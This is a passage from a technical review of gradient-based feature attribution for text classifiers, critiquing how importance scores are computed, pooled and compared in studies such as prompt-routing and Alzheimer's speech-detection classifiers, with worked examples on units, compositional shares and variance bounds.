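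A feature's rank depends on which other features the network receives. The unresolved label ranks first in the filtering network that receives only dependency labels, but it drops out of the top five when parts of speech are added, probably because whitespace carries much of the same information. Subjects rise from fifth place to first. The two groups as a whole also carry overlapping information. In a simpler test of routing, which assigns each prompt to the domain with the nearest average, accuracy was 74.6% with parts of speech, 77.1% with dependency labels and 79.4% with both. Since either group alone is nearly as accurate as both together, the accuracy of networks trained on one group does not show which group a network relies on when it has both.

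Averaging over classes can hide features that have large gradients for a particular class. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues looked at the five domains separately, adjectives had the largest gradients for medicine, though they are missing from the overall top five. The large gradients for medicine agree with an association in the data, since adjectives make up about 11% of tokens in medical prompts, compared with 5–6% in the six other prompt datasets they analysed.

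Zhang, Lin and colleagues use the rankings to derive rules of thumb that can be applied without a trained model. One is that high rates of pronouns, adverbs, subjects and attributes help to identify prompts. The rule may be correct, but the importance score cannot support it, because the score uses absolute values and so drops the sign of the gradient. Pronouns could have the same score if they were strong evidence against a text being a prompt. Supporting the rule would require comparing the shares of these features in prompts and in other texts.

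The paper introduces the gradient scores as a way to find the features that drive classification, but an appendix describes them more cautiously, as associations between features and the classifier's decisions, not the true labels. The appendix adds that the scores provide no evidence that removing whitespace from a prompt would improve the answer, and that causal claims would require experiments with rewritten prompts. "Association" is too weak a word for what the scores show about the network itself, since a gradient is an exact property of the network. The caution is right about the quality of answers, because the networks were never given any answers. The appendix does not settle the more basic question of whether anyone can change the share of whitespace in a text without changing the other shares.

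### Detecting Alzheimer's disease from speech

Balagopalan, Shkaruta and Novikova (2019), in *Impact of ASR on Alzheimer's Disease Detection*, scored whole groups of features. They studied how errors in automatic speech recognition (ASR) affect a classifier that detects Alzheimer's disease. Their main dataset, DementiaBank, has recordings of 210 people describing a picture. It includes 180 recordings from 117 people with an Alzheimer's diagnosis and 229 from 93 healthy people.

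The study's 2019 preprint and its workshop version, Balagopalan and colleagues (2020), use different networks and importance formulas. The workshop version uses 507 features of speech and language. Syntactic features include the mean length of clauses and counts of grammar rules, such as a verb phrase made of a verb and a prepositional phrase. Discourse features describe a graph in which each word is a node with a link to the next word. Lexical richness covers the familiarity of nouns, the age at which people usually learn a word, and the frequency of each part of speech. Other features describe pauses, the content of the picture, coherence and the sound of the voice.

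This study therefore counts part-of-speech frequencies as lexical, whereas Zhang, Lin and colleagues put them in a set they call "Syntactic". So the claim that syntax matters more than vocabulary can mean different things in the two papers, even with the same scoring formula.

A network with two hidden layers classified 80.2% of the recordings correctly from manual transcripts and 75.0% from automatic ones. Balagopalan and colleagues then added artificial errors to the manual transcripts. Deleting 40% of the words lowered the F1 score by more than 10%, while replacing the same number lowered it by 6.3% and inserting the same number lowered it by 2.8%. They also found that 18 features correlated more strongly with the number of deletions than with the other errors, and 15 of these were features of syntax and discourse. They used gradients as evidence that the classifier relies on such features,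 to connect this finding to the fall in performance.

Their formula differentiates the loss L and averages the derivative over the N training recordings, keeping the sign:

imp_k = (1/N) Σᵢ ∂Lᵢ/∂xᵢₖ.

Here xᵢₖ is feature k of recording i. They repeat this for the ten training sets of a cross-validation, which holds out a different tenth of the data each time, and average the ten results. Only then do they take absolute values, which they average within each group. The paper reports these normalized scores, in columns for healthy controls (HC) and Alzheimer's disease (AD):

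| Feature group | HC | AD |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax and discourse | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Lexical richness | 0.91 | 0.92 |

The scores are averages over only the ten most important features. If these are the top ten of all 507, one group may contribute seven features and the other three, and the rest of each group has no effect on its score. If they are the top ten from each group, the larger group has an advantage. Suppose the importance scores in both groups are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that neither group is more important. The ten largest of n such scores have an expected average of 1 − 5.5/(n + 1), which is 0.95 for a group of 100 features and 0.91 for a group of 60. The difference is close to the published gap of 0.03. These group sizes are invented, and real scores are unlikely to be spread so evenly, but the example shows that such a small gap between top-ten averages is weak evidence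 of a difference between groups. The workshop paper's table also lists 37 and 18 features beside the scores, but these are the numbers of features significantly correlated with deletions, not the sizes of the groups.

It is also unclear what the two columns measure. The network in the 2019 preprint had 505 inputs and two internal components, one for the probability that a speaker is healthy and one for the probability of Alzheimer's disease. The preprint differentiated each component instead of the loss, which explains its two columns. The workshop version has a new network, new inputs and a formula with only one loss, but its four group scores match the preprint's to two decimals. They may therefore come from the earlier network and formula.

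The preprint's formula also has an error. It is meant to subtract a feature's average gradient in Alzheimer's recordings from its average in healthy recordings, but as printed it subtracts the sums. If a feature has the same gradient g in every recording, the result should be zero, but the formula gives 229g − 180g = 49g because there are more healthy recordings.

### Why signed loss gradients average to zero

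More seriously, the workshop version's formula gives every feature a score of zero if training has fully converged, however much the network uses that feature. The following argument does not come from Balagopalan and colleagues.

Each unit h in the network's first layer receives a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, called the bias:

z_h = Σₖ W_hk xₖ + b_h.

A feature can affect the loss only through these sums. By the chain rule,

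∂L/∂xₖ = Σ_h W_hk ∂L/∂z_h.

The bias enters the same sum with a coefficient of 1, so ∂L/∂b_h = ∂L/∂z_h. Substituting this and averaging over the training set gives

average of ∂L/∂xₖ = Σ_h W_hk × (average of ∂L/∂b_h).

The average on the right is the derivative of the training loss with respect to the bias b_h. At a stationary point of the loss, this derivative is zero for every unit, so the sum on the right is zero for every feature, whatever the weights are.

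Adding the same small amount to one feature in every training text has the same effect as adjusting the first layer's biases. Training has already set those biases so that small adjustments no longer change the average loss.

In the logistic model, the derivative of the loss with respect to feature k is (p − y)wₖ, so its average is wₖ times the difference between the average prediction and the actual share of class 1. In a fully trained model with an intercept, the average prediction equals that share on the training data. If 44% of the training recordings come from people with Alzheimer's disease, the average predicted probability is also 0.44, so the signed average of the derivative is zero even for a feature with a weight of 100.

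The proof requires that the features feed directly into a layer with biases, and that the importance score and the training loss average over the same texts with the same weighting. Many training procedures penalize large weights, and this penalty must exclude the first-layer biases, as it often does. A common rescaling of the features before training doesn't affect the proof, because it only multiplies each derivative by a constant.

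Real training usually stops before an exact stationary point, so the averages are small rather than zero, and their sizes depend on which biases were still changing. Suppose feature A has a weight of 3 into the first unit and none into the second, while feature B has a weight of 1 into the second unit only. If the remaining derivatives for the two biases are 0.001 and 0.01, A scores 0.003 and B scores 0.01, so B ranks higher. If the derivatives are swapped, A scores 0.03 and B scores 0.001, so the order reverses even though the weights into the first layer are the same. Averaging signed scores over ten training runs can cancel them further. Normalization then hides the problem, because the top feature gets a score near 1 even if its original score was tiny.

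Taking absolute values before averaging avoids this cancellation. In the logistic model, the score becomes |wₖ| times the average absolute prediction error, so the score is zero only if the weight is zero or every prediction is perfect.

If the columns in the table above are separate averages for the two diagnoses, they need not be zero. The sum over all recordings would be zero at a stationary point, so for each feature the sum over Alzheimer's recordings would be equal and opposite to the sum over healthy ones. With 180 Alzheimer's recordings and 229 healthy ones, the Alzheimer's average for every feature would be 229/180, or about 1.27, times as large as the healthy average, with the opposite sign. Both columns would so rank the features in the same order and, after normalization, give the same scores. The published columns differ by only 0.01, but scores so close to the top of the scale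 could be similar for other reasons.

Balagopalan and colleagues' finding that deletions lower performance the most does not depend on the gradient scores, because they measured it directly. The scores add little support for their explanation, which is that deletions distort syntactic and discourse features. A more direct test would replace only those features with values from the damaged transcripts and measure how much performance falls.

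### Pooling and group size

Even if every feature's score is sound, which group ranks first can depend on how the scores are pooled. The left half of the table applies four pooling rules to a made-up example, in which group A has two features with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 and group B has ten features with scores of 0.3 each. The right half applies the same rules to the five largest scores in the filtering network with all 63 features. Two of these scores belong to dependency labels (0.648 and 0.622) and three to parts of speech (0.640, 0.594 and 0.561).

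| Pooling rule | Group A | Group B | Dependency labels | Parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | **0.50** | 0.30 | **0.635** | 0.598 |
| Maximum | **0.90** | 0.30 | **0.648** | 0.640 |
| Sum | 1.00 | **3.00** | 1.270 | **1.795** |
| L2 norm | 0.91 | **0.95** | 0.898 | **1.038** |

In both examples, one group ranks higher by mean and maximum, and the other ranks higher by sum and L2 norm. The prompt example covers only the top five features. The other 43 dependency labels and 15 parts of speech can each have any score up to 0.561, so the published scores are enough to rank the full groups only by maximum.

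For the gradient at a single text, the maximum magnitude in a group is the largest response to changing one feature by a small fixed amount, and the mean is the average response. The sum (an L1 norm) and the L2 norm measure the largest response to a coordinated change in the features, as they do for the coordinates of an embedding. A researcher could use the maximum to check whether the classifier is sensitive to any syntactic feature, and the sum or the L2 norm to estimate how far a coordinated change in syntax could move the output, though such a change may be impossible in a real text.

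The sum also depends on how finely the annotation scheme divides the language. Suppose a parser has one label for subjects, with an importance score of 0.6. A newer version gives active and passive subjects separate labels, as spaCy does, but the classifier treats the two alike. Each new feature has a score of 0.6, so the sum rises to 1.2 and the L2 norm to 0.85, even though the classifier's behavior hasn't changed. The mean and the maximum stay at 0.6. But the mean falls when a group gains unused labels. Adding ten to group A, each with a score of zero, lowers its mean from 0.5 to 0.08 and leaves its other three scores unchanged.

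A researcher who averages over texts must also choose whether to do so before or after pooling the features in each group. Suppose a group has two features, with absolute gradients of (1, 0) in one text and (0, 1) in another. If the researcher averages each feature over the texts first, both features score 0.5, and the group has a maximum of 0.5 and an L2 norm of 0.71. If the researcher pools within each text first, both measures are 1 in each text, so they average 1. Pooling first better describes a group that has an influential feature in every text, but not always the same one. The order makes no difference for the sum and the mean.

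To account for group size, one can compare a group's score with those of many random groups of the same size. If the summed score for 45 dependency labels is no higher than that for most random sets of 45 features, the group's high rank comes from its size. This comparison does not correct for differences in units or for correlated features.

Contribution scores are better summed, because adding signed integrated gradients within each group preserves completeness, meaning that the group totals still add up to the change in output. If two syntactic features contribute +2 and −1.5 to a logit, their group contributes +0.5. Summing absolute values would give 3.5, which measures the total size of the features' contributions regardless of sign but loses completeness.

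### Token scores by part of speech

When a classifier runs on embeddings, researchers can also compare parts of speech by computing a score for each token, tagging the text and pooling the scores of tokens with the same tag. The pooled score for nouns describes how the output responds to the noun tokens in the text. It does not measure sensitivity to the proportion of nouns, because the model has no input for that proportion.

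Two ways of pooling token scores give quite different rankings. In *Enjoy the Salience*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) averaged the scores for each part-of-speech tag. They calculated each score by multiplying the token's attention weight by the derivative of the prediction with respect to that weight. In their transformer classifiers, attention weights determine how much of each token's vector is mixed into other vectors. For film reviews, interjections, proper nouns, coordinating conjunctions and nouns had the highest averages in the standard model. The result for interjections makes sense because they express feelings, but conjunctions are harder to explain as evidence of sentiment.

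*Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) reports each part-of-speech tag's share of the total attribution. The model it studies turns sentences into vectors and is not a classifier. Nouns, verbs and proper nouns have the largest shares, which the paper interprets as reflecting their central role in meaning.

Word frequency alone should produce some of this contrast. In the seven prompt datasets of Zhang, Lin and colleagues, nouns make up 19–26% of tokens and interjections less than 0.4%. Suppose a text of 100 tokens has 25 nouns with a score of 0.02 each and one interjection with a score of 0.10. The nouns have the higher total, 0.50, although the interjection's average score is five times as high. Dividing a tag's share of attribution by its share of tokens corrects for frequency. The result equals the tag's average score divided by the average over all tokens, so a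 value above 1 means that the tag's tokens score higher than average.

The correction matters for one conclusion of *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*. Among dependency labels, roots, subjects and objects have the largest shares of attribution, and the paper treats the root's large share as support for dependency grammar. But a standard parse gives every sentence one root, which is 10% of the words in a ten-word sentence, and the root is usually the main verb. Its large share could therefore reflect its frequency or the importance of verbs. The result supports dependency grammar only if the root scores higher than other verbs.

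An average per tag can also hide large differences within the tag. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* averaged scores by part of speech in language models that processed three stories, and found that scores ranged much more widely among content words, such as nouns and verbs, than among function words. An average for nouns may poorly describe a model that responds strongly to a few nouns and hardly at all to the rest.

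Pooling can also produce a ranking of words for a whole class. In *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions*, Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2021) did this for a classifier that sorts web pages by genre. They summed the integrated gradients over the coordinates of each token's embedding and rescaled the scores in each document to an L2 norm of 1. If a word was split into several tokens, they gave it the highest of the tokens' scores. They kept the top 20 words in each correctly classified document, averaged the words' scores for each class, and removed words that were selected in only a few training runs.

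Each step favours some words over others. After rescaling, 100 tokens with equal scores get 0.1 each, and 400 such tokens get 0.05 each, so a word in a short document can more easily score high. Taking the maximum gives words with several tokens more chances at a high score. Keeping only the top 20 favours words that matter a lot in a few documents, if a word's average leaves out the documents where it missed the top 20. This may be why "psalms" is the highest-ranked word for opinion texts, averaging 0.71, ahead of "weblog" and "review". The ranking still gave sensible keywords for most genres, such as "recipe" and "tips" for how-to pages. It is better for finding words that can indicate a genre than for estimating how much the classifier uses them overall.

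Merging fine-grained scores does not necessarily make them more reliable. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) reports that a measure of agreement between attributions never exceeded 0.6 for word scores pooled from smaller pieces of speech, although pooling might be expected to smooth out small variations. Methods that alter the input and observe the output were much more reliable on word-based tasks when they altered whole words from the start. These methods do not use gradients, but the result is a reason to consider scoring a group directly.

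### Integrated directional gradients

Sikdar, Bhattacharya and Heese (2021), in *Integrated Directional Gradients*, propose a gradient method for this. A user first supplies a family of meaningful groups. For text, these are the coordinates of each embedding, the tokens, the words, the phrases in a parse tree and the whole sentence. For each group S, the method takes the change from a baseline b to the input x, sets it to zero outside the group and scales it to length 1. It then averages the slope of the output in this direction along the straight path from b to x:

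IDG(S) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(b + α(x − b)) · ẑ_S dα,

where ẑ_S is the scaled change. The absolute value of IDG(S), divided by the total over all groups in the family, is the group's dividend. The final score v(S) adds up the dividends of S and of every group in the family that S contains. For example, the score of a phrase includes the dividends of its words, their tokens and all the coordinates of those tokens. As the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) summarizes it, a group's importance is the sum of the dividends of its subsets.

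All dividends are zero or positive, so a group never scores lower than any of its parts, and the whole input always scores 1. Sikdar and colleagues require this because they treat features as players cooperating to produce the output and assume that cooperation can only help. The sign of IDG(S) separately shows whether the group pushes towards the predicted class or away from it.

They interpret the dividend of a group with several features as the importance of the interaction between them. The formula does not support this interpretation. Since the direction ẑ_S is constant along the path, the integral can be worked out term by term:

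IDG(S) = (sum of the integrated gradients of the features in S) / (length of the change in S).

The group's slope therefore depends only on the integrated gradients of the single features and how much each feature changes. For example, the features in f = x₁ + x₂ do not interact. With the input (1, 1) and a baseline of zero, each feature has an IDG of 1, and the pair has an IDG of 2/√2, or about 1.41. Dividing by the total of 3.41 gives dividends of 0.29 for each feature and 0.41 for the pair, so the method assigns 41% of the importance to an interaction that does not exist.

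In the main worked example, the dividends of phrases have almost no effect, so phrases get nearly all of their scores from their words. A sentiment classifier labelled "Frenetic but not really funny." as negative. The words "not", "really" and "funny" scored 0.165, 0.099 and 0.189, which add up to 0.453, and the phrase "not really funny" scored 0.454. The scores of "Frenetic" and "but" add up to 0.406, and the two words together scored 0.407.

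This follows from the large number of coordinates. For a single coordinate, the size of IDG is the absolute value of the average partial derivative along the path. Each token has 768 coordinates, so its score includes the sum of 768 such values, which is an L1 norm. The slope for a whole phrase cannot exceed the L2 norm of the average gradient, which is usually far smaller than the L1 norm with this many coordinates. In practice, the method comes close to adding up the sensitivities of all the coordinates in a phrase, so longer phrases tend to score higher.

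The same would happen with measured features. If the family consists of 18 parts of speech, 45 dependency labels, the two groups and the full set, each group's score includes the dividends of all its members, so the dependency group has an advantage because it has 27 more features than the part-of-speech group.

Sikdar and colleagues show that the scores and signs fit several reviews in which a negative clause outweighs a positive one. They did not run quantitative tests that delete words, because a text with missing words may be unlike anything the model saw in training. They also claim as an advantage that their method avoids such unfamiliar inputs. This is hard to accept, because the method follows the same straight-line path as integrated gradients and passes through the same unfamiliar inputs.

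A measure of interaction must separate the joint effect of two features from the sum of their individual effects. Integrated Hessians, also covered in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, do this with second derivatives, which measure how one feature's gradient changes when another feature changes. For the function x₁ + x₂, this second derivative is zero, and so is the interaction score. The method has to score pairs of features, and even 63 linguistic features form 1,953 pairs.

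## Units, proportions and the scale of the output

A partial derivative is a change in the output divided by a change in a feature, so its size depends on the units of both. Features of the same network often have different units, and the outputs of two networks may be on different scales. Until a researcher accounts for these differences, a larger gradient need not mean a more important feature.

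### Units of the features

In the letter classifier, the logit rises by 10 per unit of pronoun share, which runs from 0 for a text without pronouns to 1 for a text of only pronouns. Recording pronouns in percentage points instead leaves the predictions unchanged but reduces the derivative to 0.1, so adjectives, at −4, replace pronouns as the feature with the largest gradient magnitude.

Many feature sets mix units that, unlike fractions and percentages, can't be converted into one another. Balagopalan and colleagues, for example, used speech features that included clause lengths, word frequencies and pauses, and there is no obvious way to say how many extra words per clause equal a longer pause.

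The usual remedy is to standardise each feature, which means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation over the texts. One unit is then one standard deviation. By the chain rule, each derivative becomes the old derivative times the feature's standard deviation, and this can reverse a ranking:

| Feature | Slope | Standard deviation | Slope × deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
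| B | 3 | 0.08 | 0.24 |

A has the steeper slope, but it varies so little between texts that its typical variation moves the output less than half as far as B's. The slopes are useful to an editor who can change either feature by 0.01, because that change moves the output by 0.10 for A and only 0.03 for B. The last column is more useful for explaining why the classifier's output differs from text to text.

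A feature's standard deviation depends on the texts it is measured on, not on the classifier. If B's deviation is 0.08 in a mixed collection but 0.02 among business letters, its standardised score falls from 0.24 to 0.06. A then ranks above B again if A's deviation is still 0.01. A ranking of standardised gradients is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the deviations and the texts they came from.

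Subtracting the average from a feature doesn't change its gradient, but it changes gradient times input. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that give identical outputs for handwritten digits, one with pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other with values from −1 to 0. The networks had identical gradients but different results for gradient times input. When features are standardised, the standard deviation cancels out of gradient times input, and the average text becomes the baseline.

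Zhang, Lin and colleagues do not report whether their prompt classifiers received raw or standardised shares, but the gradient scores are probably per standard deviation. The routing network for parts of speech gave its chosen domain an average probability of 0.88. With five classes, this requires the chosen domain's logit to exceed the others by about 3.4 if the other four are tied. The largest gradient score was 2.07, for whitespace, and nouns had 0.66. If these were slopes per unit of raw share, turning a tenth of a text's tokens from nouns into whitespace would move a typical logit by at most about 0.3. That seems far too little for a network that assigns high probabilities to different domains for different texts.

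An arbitrary choice of units can have large practical effects. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) studies gradients with respect to a network's internal weights. Engineers use these gradients to decide which attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) they can delete. Multiplying one set of a head's weights by a constant and dividing a matching set by the same constant leaves every output unchanged but rescales the gradients. In one sentiment classifier, this changed four of the 22 heads that a gradient ranking selected for deletion. After deletion, one version was 51% accurate and the other 95%. Input gradients don't have this problem, because they depend only on the function that the network computes, but they do depend on the units of its inputs.

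### Shares that sum to one

The shares of all parts of speech in a text sum to 1, so one share cannot rise unless another falls. But a partial derivative measures the effect of raising one share while the others stay fixed. The network can compute an output for such an input, but no text could produce that input, and the training data do not determine what the output should be.

A linear classifier with three tags might have the weights (2, −1, 0). Adding 1 to every weight gives (3, 0, 1). Since the shares sum to 1, this raises the logit of every text by 1, and lowering the model's constant term by 1 cancels the rise. The two versions therefore give every text the same logit, such as 0.7 for a text with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. But ranking the tags by magnitude puts the second tag above the third in the first version and below it in the other.

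The same problem affects nonlinear models. For any smooth function h, adding h(x) × (Σxᵢ − 1) to the output changes nothing for real texts, because their shares sum to one, but it adds h(x) to every partial derivative. This amount can differ from text to text, so the data do not determine the mean absolute gradient with respect to a share.

The data can determine only the difference between two partial derivatives, which measures the response to turning some tokens with one tag into tokens with another. The simplest fix is to subtract the mean partial derivative at each text from each partial derivative before taking absolute values. The table shows this fix and two others for the text with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Each fix gives both versions of the classifier the same scores.

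| Score | Tag 1 | Tag 2 | Tag 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, first version | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Weights, second version | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Minus the mean | 1.67 | −1.33 | −0.33 |
| Minus the share-weighted mean | 1.30 | −1.70 | −0.70 |
| Log-ratio | 0.65 | −0.51 | −0.14 |

Subtracting the plain mean gives the response when one share rises and all three shares then fall by the same amount to restore the sum. This can quickly push a rare tag's share below zero. Subtracting the share-weighted mean, Σxⱼ ∂f/∂xⱼ, avoids this problem. It gives the response to adding tokens with one tag to the text, which dilutes all existing tokens in proportion. Tag 1 ranks first with the plain mean and tag 2 with the weighted mean, so a researcher has to choose which change to measure.

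The classifier can also take log-ratios instead of shares, such as the logarithm of the ratio of the pronoun share to the noun share. In a log-contrast model, the logit is a constant plus a weighted sum of the logarithms of the shares. The weights must add up to zero, which rules out adding a constant to all of them. *Supervised Learning and Model Analysis with Compositional Data* (2022) presents KernelBiome, a method for data that consist of parts of a whole. KernelBiome gives each part an influence score that equals its weight in a log-contrast model and also applies to more flexible models.

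Log-ratios are awkward for text because zero has no logarithm, and a short text has a share of zero for many tags. Researchers can replace the zeros with a small number, but the choice of number may affect the results. Computing a log-ratio score for a classifier already trained on shares does not require this replacement. Multiplying the share-weighted repair by the tag's own share gives the response to a small percentage increase in the tag's count, as in the last row of the table. A tag that does not occur in the text then scores zero.

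When a network receives both parts of speech and dependency labels, each set of shares has its own sum and its own free constant. Researchers have to correct the two sets separately. Otherwise, adding the same number to all 45 dependency weights could rank that whole group above parts of speech without changing any predictions.

### Standardised shares and weight decay

Standardised shares need a slightly different repair. If zᵢ is the standardised share and sᵢ its standard deviation, the condition that the shares sum to 1 becomes

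Σᵢ sᵢzᵢ = 0.

Adding a multiple of sᵢ to each partial derivative now changes no prediction. Subtracting the plain mean does not remove this free part unless all the deviations are equal. With gᵢ for the partial derivative with respect to zᵢ, a formula that does remove it is

gᵢ − sᵢ × (Σⱼ sⱼgⱼ) / (Σⱼ sⱼ²).

If the three tags have deviations of 0.10, 0.08 and 0.04, the two versions of the classifier have standardised gradients of (0.20, −0.08, 0) and (0.30, 0, 0.04). The formula turns both into (0.12, −0.14, −0.03). Subtracting the plain mean from the raw gradients and then multiplying by the deviations also removes the free part but gives (0.17, −0.11, −0.01), which reverses the order of the top two tags. Again, the two repairs measure different changes in the text.

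Weight decay, a common penalty on the squares of the weights during training, can partly remove the arbitrary part of a linear model's weights. Among sets of weights that make the same predictions, the penalty favours the one with the smallest sum of squares, which has no arbitrary part. This assumes that the penalty leaves out the constant term.

Without weight decay, the free part can remain from before training. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) analyses networks whose training data all lie in a linear subspace, as standardised shares do. In directions outside the subspace, the first-layer weights keep their random starting values unless weight decay reduces them. After T steps with learning rate η and penalty strength λ, the remaining fraction is (1 − ηλ)ᵀ. With η = λ = 0.01 and 10,000 steps, 37% remains, so weight decay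 does not guarantee that the problem is gone. These results are for plain gradient descent. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's update separately, can also change the free part during training.

*Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (2022) also found that a network's outputs away from the data depend on untrained starting weights. Adding noise to the inputs in directions in which the data don't vary can control these weights, but it can also make the network less accurate. For someone who only wants a ranking, it is easier to subtract the weights' contribution afterwards.

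In the prompt networks with 63 features, the free part affects only two of 63 independent directions and is probably small compared with the leading scores. It could still decide close cases, such as the filtering network, where subjects lead whitespace by 0.648 to 0.640. The two belong to different sets of shares, so different free constants affect them.

### A function added to every logit

A classifier's probabilities also don't determine its logit gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves all probabilities unchanged, since these depend only on the differences between logits. The loss and its gradient also stay the same, but every logit gradient changes by the gradient of g, which can be anything.

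In the letter classifier, where the logit for "report" is always 0, the mean absolute gradient over the two classes is 5 for pronouns and 2 for adjectives. Now add 20x₂ to both logits:

| | "Letter" gradient | "Report" gradient | Mean absolute gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (10, −4) | (0, 0) | (5, 2) |
| After adding 20x₂ | (10, 16) | (0, 20) | (5, 18) |

Adjectives are now far ahead, although the classifier gives every text the same probability as before.

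*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this with VGG19, an image classifier. After a deliberate alteration to the network, heatmaps based on the logits highlighted the upper left corner of the picture whatever the class, while heatmaps based on the probabilities did not change. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) adds that two ordinary training runs could also produce networks with the same outputs near a given input but very different logit gradients.

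Training does little to prevent this. For each text, the derivatives of the usual loss with respect to the logits sum to zero over the classes, so in plain gradient descent without weight decay, the sum of the last layer's weights over the classes stays at its random starting value. The sum of the logits depends on this untrained sum of weights and on what the earlier layers have learned.

Logit gradients often highlight sensible parts of an image. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest they do so because a logit can also act as a model of what inputs of its class look like. In their experiments on small photographs, making this implicit model more accurate improved the gradients' structure and explanatory power, and making it less accurate worsened both. If the same holds for text, a logit gradient may partly reflect what is typical of a class instead of what separates it from the others. A feature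 typical of every class could then score high without helping the classifier choose between them.

Adding the same function of the input to every logit does not change the gradient of the difference between two logits. In the example, the gradient of "letter" minus "report" is (10, −4) before and after the addition. With more than two classes, researchers can subtract the average of all logits from each one before differentiating. In the example, this gives a mean absolute gradient of (5, 2) in both cases. The addition does not change probability gradients either, but they mainly reflect borderline texts.

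Zhang, Lin and colleagues compute their importance score from single logits, so the score includes any function that their networks' logits share. Readers cannot tell from the published scores how large that function is, but anyone with the trained networks could find out by subtracting the average logit and recomputing the ranking.

### Comparing one task with another

Doubling all of a network's logits doubles every logit gradient and makes the network more confident, but doesn't change which class it predicts. The overall size of the gradients therefore depends on how easily the classes can be told apart, how long training lasted and how strong the weight decay was. If a linear classifier can separate its training texts perfectly and is trained without weight decay, its weights keep growing for as long as training continues, even after it classifies all of those texts correctly.

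Zhang, Lin and colleagues report that the gradients for parts of speech are two to three times as large in domain routing as in prompt filtering. For the tags in the top five for both tasks, the ratio is 2.7 for whitespace, 2.4 for proper nouns and 1.7 for nouns. They take this difference as support for using the linguistic features first for routing and then for detecting prompts.

This does not follow from the gradients. The same features give a higher F1 score in routing, so the routing classes may be easier to separate, and a network for an easier task tends to have steeper logits. Longer training or weaker weight decay could also make the logits steeper. The accuracy of the two classifiers is much better evidence of how useful the features are for each task. How useful the features are also does not determine which step should come first. The router assigns one of five domains to any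 text, even one that is not a prompt, so it would normally make sense to filter first.

Gradient magnitudes averaged over different numbers of classes are not comparable. Suppose a feature raises the logit of one class by *a* per unit and leaves the others alone. After subtracting the average logit, the mean absolute gradient is 0.5*a* with two classes but 0.32*a* with five, even though the feature separates its class from each of the others equally well.

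Relative sizes within each network are safer to compare, because dividing by a total cancels any common factor. Whitespace accounts for 31% of the total of the five largest part-of-speech scores in filtering and 39% in routing, which suggests that it stands out more in routing, at least among the leading tags. Dividing by a total does not remove the free parts of the gradients or correct for different units.

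### From gradients to variance

A small gradient can show that a feature matters little if the units are right and the features are independent. This result comes from engineering, where researchers use average gradients to find which inputs of a slow simulation they can safely hold fixed. Sobol' and Kucherenko (2009), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures and their link with global sensitivity indices*, relate such averages to each input's total share of the output's variance.

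The total share of feature i, Sᵢ, is the variance due to feature i divided by the total variance of the output, D. The variance due to feature i is half the average squared difference between the outputs for two texts that agree on every other feature but have feature i drawn independently. Sᵢ includes interactions with other features, so the shares of all features can sum to more than 1. The total share is close to reliance, since drawing a new value removes the information in the old one.

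If the features are independent, then

Sᵢ ≤ Cᵢ × νᵢ / D,

where νᵢ is the average of (∂f/∂xᵢ)² and Cᵢ is a constant that depends on the feature's distribution. The proof fixes all other features and treats the output as a function of feature i alone. An output with a small average squared slope cannot vary much, and a Poincaré inequality gives the exact limit. Averaging over the other features then gives the result. Sobol' and Kucherenko prove it for the uniform distribution on [0, 1] and the Gaussian distribution. The review by Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, lists others.

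| Distribution of the feature | Constant Cᵢ | Constant divided by variance |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 1/π² ≈ 0.101 | 1.22 |
| Uniform from a to b | (b − a)²/π² | 1.22 |
| Gaussian with variance σ² | σ² | 1 |
| Exponential with rate λ | 4/λ² | 4 |

For a Gaussian feature, the constant is the variance, so Cᵢνᵢ is the mean squared gradient after standardisation. This gives a reason beyond convenience to multiply gradients by standard deviations. If A and B in the first table are independent Gaussian features of a linear model with no other inputs, they account for 15% and 85% of the output variance. For a skewed feature, such as an exponentially distributed one, the standardised gradient gives a weaker guarantee.

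The bound uses squared gradients, whereas most rankings of text features use absolute ones. The difference matters for features that have a large effect in a few texts. A derivative of 100 in 1% of texts and zero in the rest has the same mean absolute value as a derivative of 1 everywhere, but its mean square is 100 times as large. A small mean absolute gradient therefore can't rule out that a feature accounts for a large share of the variance unless one also knows how large the derivative can get. Sobol' and Kucherenko recommend squared gradients for this reason, and they take no more computation than absolute ones.

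A large gradient does not prove that a feature has a large share. Consider

f(x) = ε sin(x/ε)

with a small ε. Its derivative is cos(x/ε), which has a mean square of about 0.5 if x varies over a range much wider than ε. But the output never leaves the interval from −ε to ε, and its variance is only about ε²/2. Let ε be 0.01, and add 0.5y, where x and y are independent Gaussian features with a variance of 1. The mean absolute gradient is about 0.64 for x and 0.5 for y, so x ranks first, yet it accounts for only about 0.02% of the variance.

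Gradients can also mislead for less extreme functions. Sobol' and Kucherenko construct one with four inputs in which the first two have equal total shares of the variance, 0.289 each, but mean squared gradients of 1.22 and 3.26. The second input's mean squared gradient is larger than those of the other three combined. For a smoother test function with fifteen Gaussian inputs, the bound was at most 26% above the true share. How well a ranking by gradients matches a ranking by variance therefore depends on how strongly the model curves, which average gradients do not measure.

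The signed average of the gradient can help here. Kucherenko and Song (2016), in *Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol' Sensitivity Indices*, prove a lower bound for Gaussian features. For independent, standardised Gaussian features, the two bounds together are

(average gradient)² ≤ variance due to the feature ≤ average squared gradient.

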